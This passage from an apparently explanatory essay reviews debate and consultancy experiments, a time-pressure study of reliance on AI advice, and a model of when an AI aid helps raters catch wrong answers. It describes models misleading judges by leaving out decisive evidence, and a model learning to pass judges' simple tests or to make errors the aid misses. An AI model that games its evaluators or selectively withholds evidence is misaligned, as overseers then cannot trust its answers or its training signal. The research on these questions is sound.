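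Accurate quotations can still mislead a judge if they leave out the decisive passage. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get the model to reveal important evidence against its answer. They often asked for such evidence, but they couldn't tell whether the model had left some out or there was none. A rater with the source can search for the missing evidence, but she needs time and some idea of what to look for.

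In a debate, each model has an incentive to quote a relevant passage that its opponent leaves out. This worked fairly well, but not always. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. A tight time limit would probably make such mistakes more common.

Debate judges also knew better which of their answers to trust than the judges in the two-turn study did. In debates where judges couldn't ask questions, they gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the less confident answers were right. A company could send those less confident answers to someone with time to read the story. But nobody has tested whether judges' confidence would be as informative if they had to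 read the debate quickly.

### Does hurry make people follow bad advice?

None of these experiments varied the time limit, so they can't show whether hurried people check an AI less carefully. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Participants played doctors who chose one of several medicines for a sick alien, based on its symptoms and a list of rules. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker but valid one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always copying it would have scored 0.70 on average.

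In the clearer of two experiments, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to see a 60-second timer for each puzzle, along with a countdown for the whole session. The timer put pressure on people without strictly limiting their time on each puzzle. If they took longer than the recommended 60 seconds, it turned red and kept counting.

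Some participants got no advice. Some saw advice alongside the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

| Advice | Timer | Score | Time per puzzle | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 seconds | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 seconds | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 seconds | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 seconds | 59% |
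| After own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 seconds | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 seconds | 44% |

The advice more than made up for lost time, judging by the average score. People who had both the timer and immediate advice scored higher than people who had neither, in about half the time per puzzle. But the timer also led people to follow more of the flawed recommendations, 59% instead of 41%.

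Most of that change doesn't show up in the average score. Flawed advice appeared on 40% of the puzzles, so an increase of 18 percentage points means people followed it on about 7 more puzzles out of every 100. Half of the flawed advice still earned half credit. A company that tracked only its raters' average score could easily miss this effect.

A person "followed" a flawed recommendation if their answer matched it. Some people would have chosen the same medicine without advice, especially when it was valid but not the best, and hurrying alone could have made that more common. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people without advice chose those medicines, so reliance on the AI may not account for all 18 points.

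Under the timer, people who answered before seeing the advice followed flawed advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice immediately. But they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their average score wasn't significantly higher. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An exploratory analysis suggests that it may be worthwhile for people who tend to follow flawed advice. Their accuracy on hard puzzles under the timer was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately.

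Time pressure didn't always make people rely more on the AI. Another group was randomly given no advice, immediate advice or later advice on each puzzle. They followed flawed advice 50% of the time without a timer and 44% with one. In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. The share of flawed immediate advice they followed rose only from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

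The alternating blocks probably weakened that comparison, because people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was gone. If raters behave the same way, a rushed batch may lead them to hurry through the next one, even when they have plenty of time.

Swaroop and colleagues also summarize two other studies. In experiments by Cao and colleagues (2023), people made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Giving them less time for the first decision didn't consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people who had more time were less likely to accept an AI's recommendation and more likely to use their own knowledge.

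Most of these results are consistent with people tending to keep the answer they already have when time runs out. They keep the AI's answer if it comes first, and their own if they have already given one. Keeping their own protects them from bad advice but also makes them ignore good advice. This resembles the earlier case of a rater who has to decide what to do with answers she hasn't checked.

In the puzzles, all of the information was on the screen, and the AI gave a reason that people could check within seconds. A rater would need longer to check a claim about a 5,000-word story, so she might rely on the AI even more under time pressure. But she may be more cautious if she knows that the AI is often wrong.

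### What must an aid do to be useful?

The chatbot in the five-minute test is now several generations old. By 2024, a person who copied the answers of a model with access to the story would have been more accurate than the people who judged debates for Khan and colleagues, but wouldn't have caught any of the model's mistakes. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a person and an AI judge well together.

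A better test is whether judges accept fewer wrong answers with the aid than without it in the same total time, including the time they spend reading its output. They must also accept as many right answers, or the aid may only have made them stricter. Researchers should report results separately for cases where the aid is wrong.

Suppose a hurried rater accepts 40% of wrong answers without help. With an aid, she accepts 10% of the wrong answers it flags and 90% of those it endorses. If the aid endorses a share s of the wrong answers, her false acceptance rate is

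0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

Suppose a more careful rater checks the aid's quotations and accepts only 60% of the wrong answers it endorses. She then accepts wrong answers at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5s.

| Wrong answers the aid endorses | Trusting rater accepts | Careful rater accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 15% |
| 25% | 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 70% | 48% |

The trusting rater does better with the aid than without it only if the aid endorses fewer than 37.5% of wrong answers. For the careful rater, the limit is 60%. Even when the aid helps them overall, both raters do worse on the wrong answers it endorses than they would without it. A company might accept this if such answers are rare and do little harm.

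Errors that the aid doesn't flag may not stay rare if the company uses the ratings to train a model. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model learned to produce programs that passed the simple tests judges tended to write, and a model could likewise learn to make errors that the aid misses. The raters would then move toward the bottom of the table, even though neither they nor the aid had changed. The risk is probably greater if the aid and the model that writes the answers are copies of the same system, because they may miss the same errors.

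A random sample of answers is a poor way to measure how well raters do when an AI aid endorses a wrong answer. If the aid endorses 5% of wrong answers, a sample of 200 wrong answers will include only about ten of these. Researchers would have to collect or construct many more, then randomly assign raters to judge them with or without the aid under several time limits. With 200 raters in each group, each judging one answer, they could estimate the difference in false acceptance rates to within about 10 percentage points.
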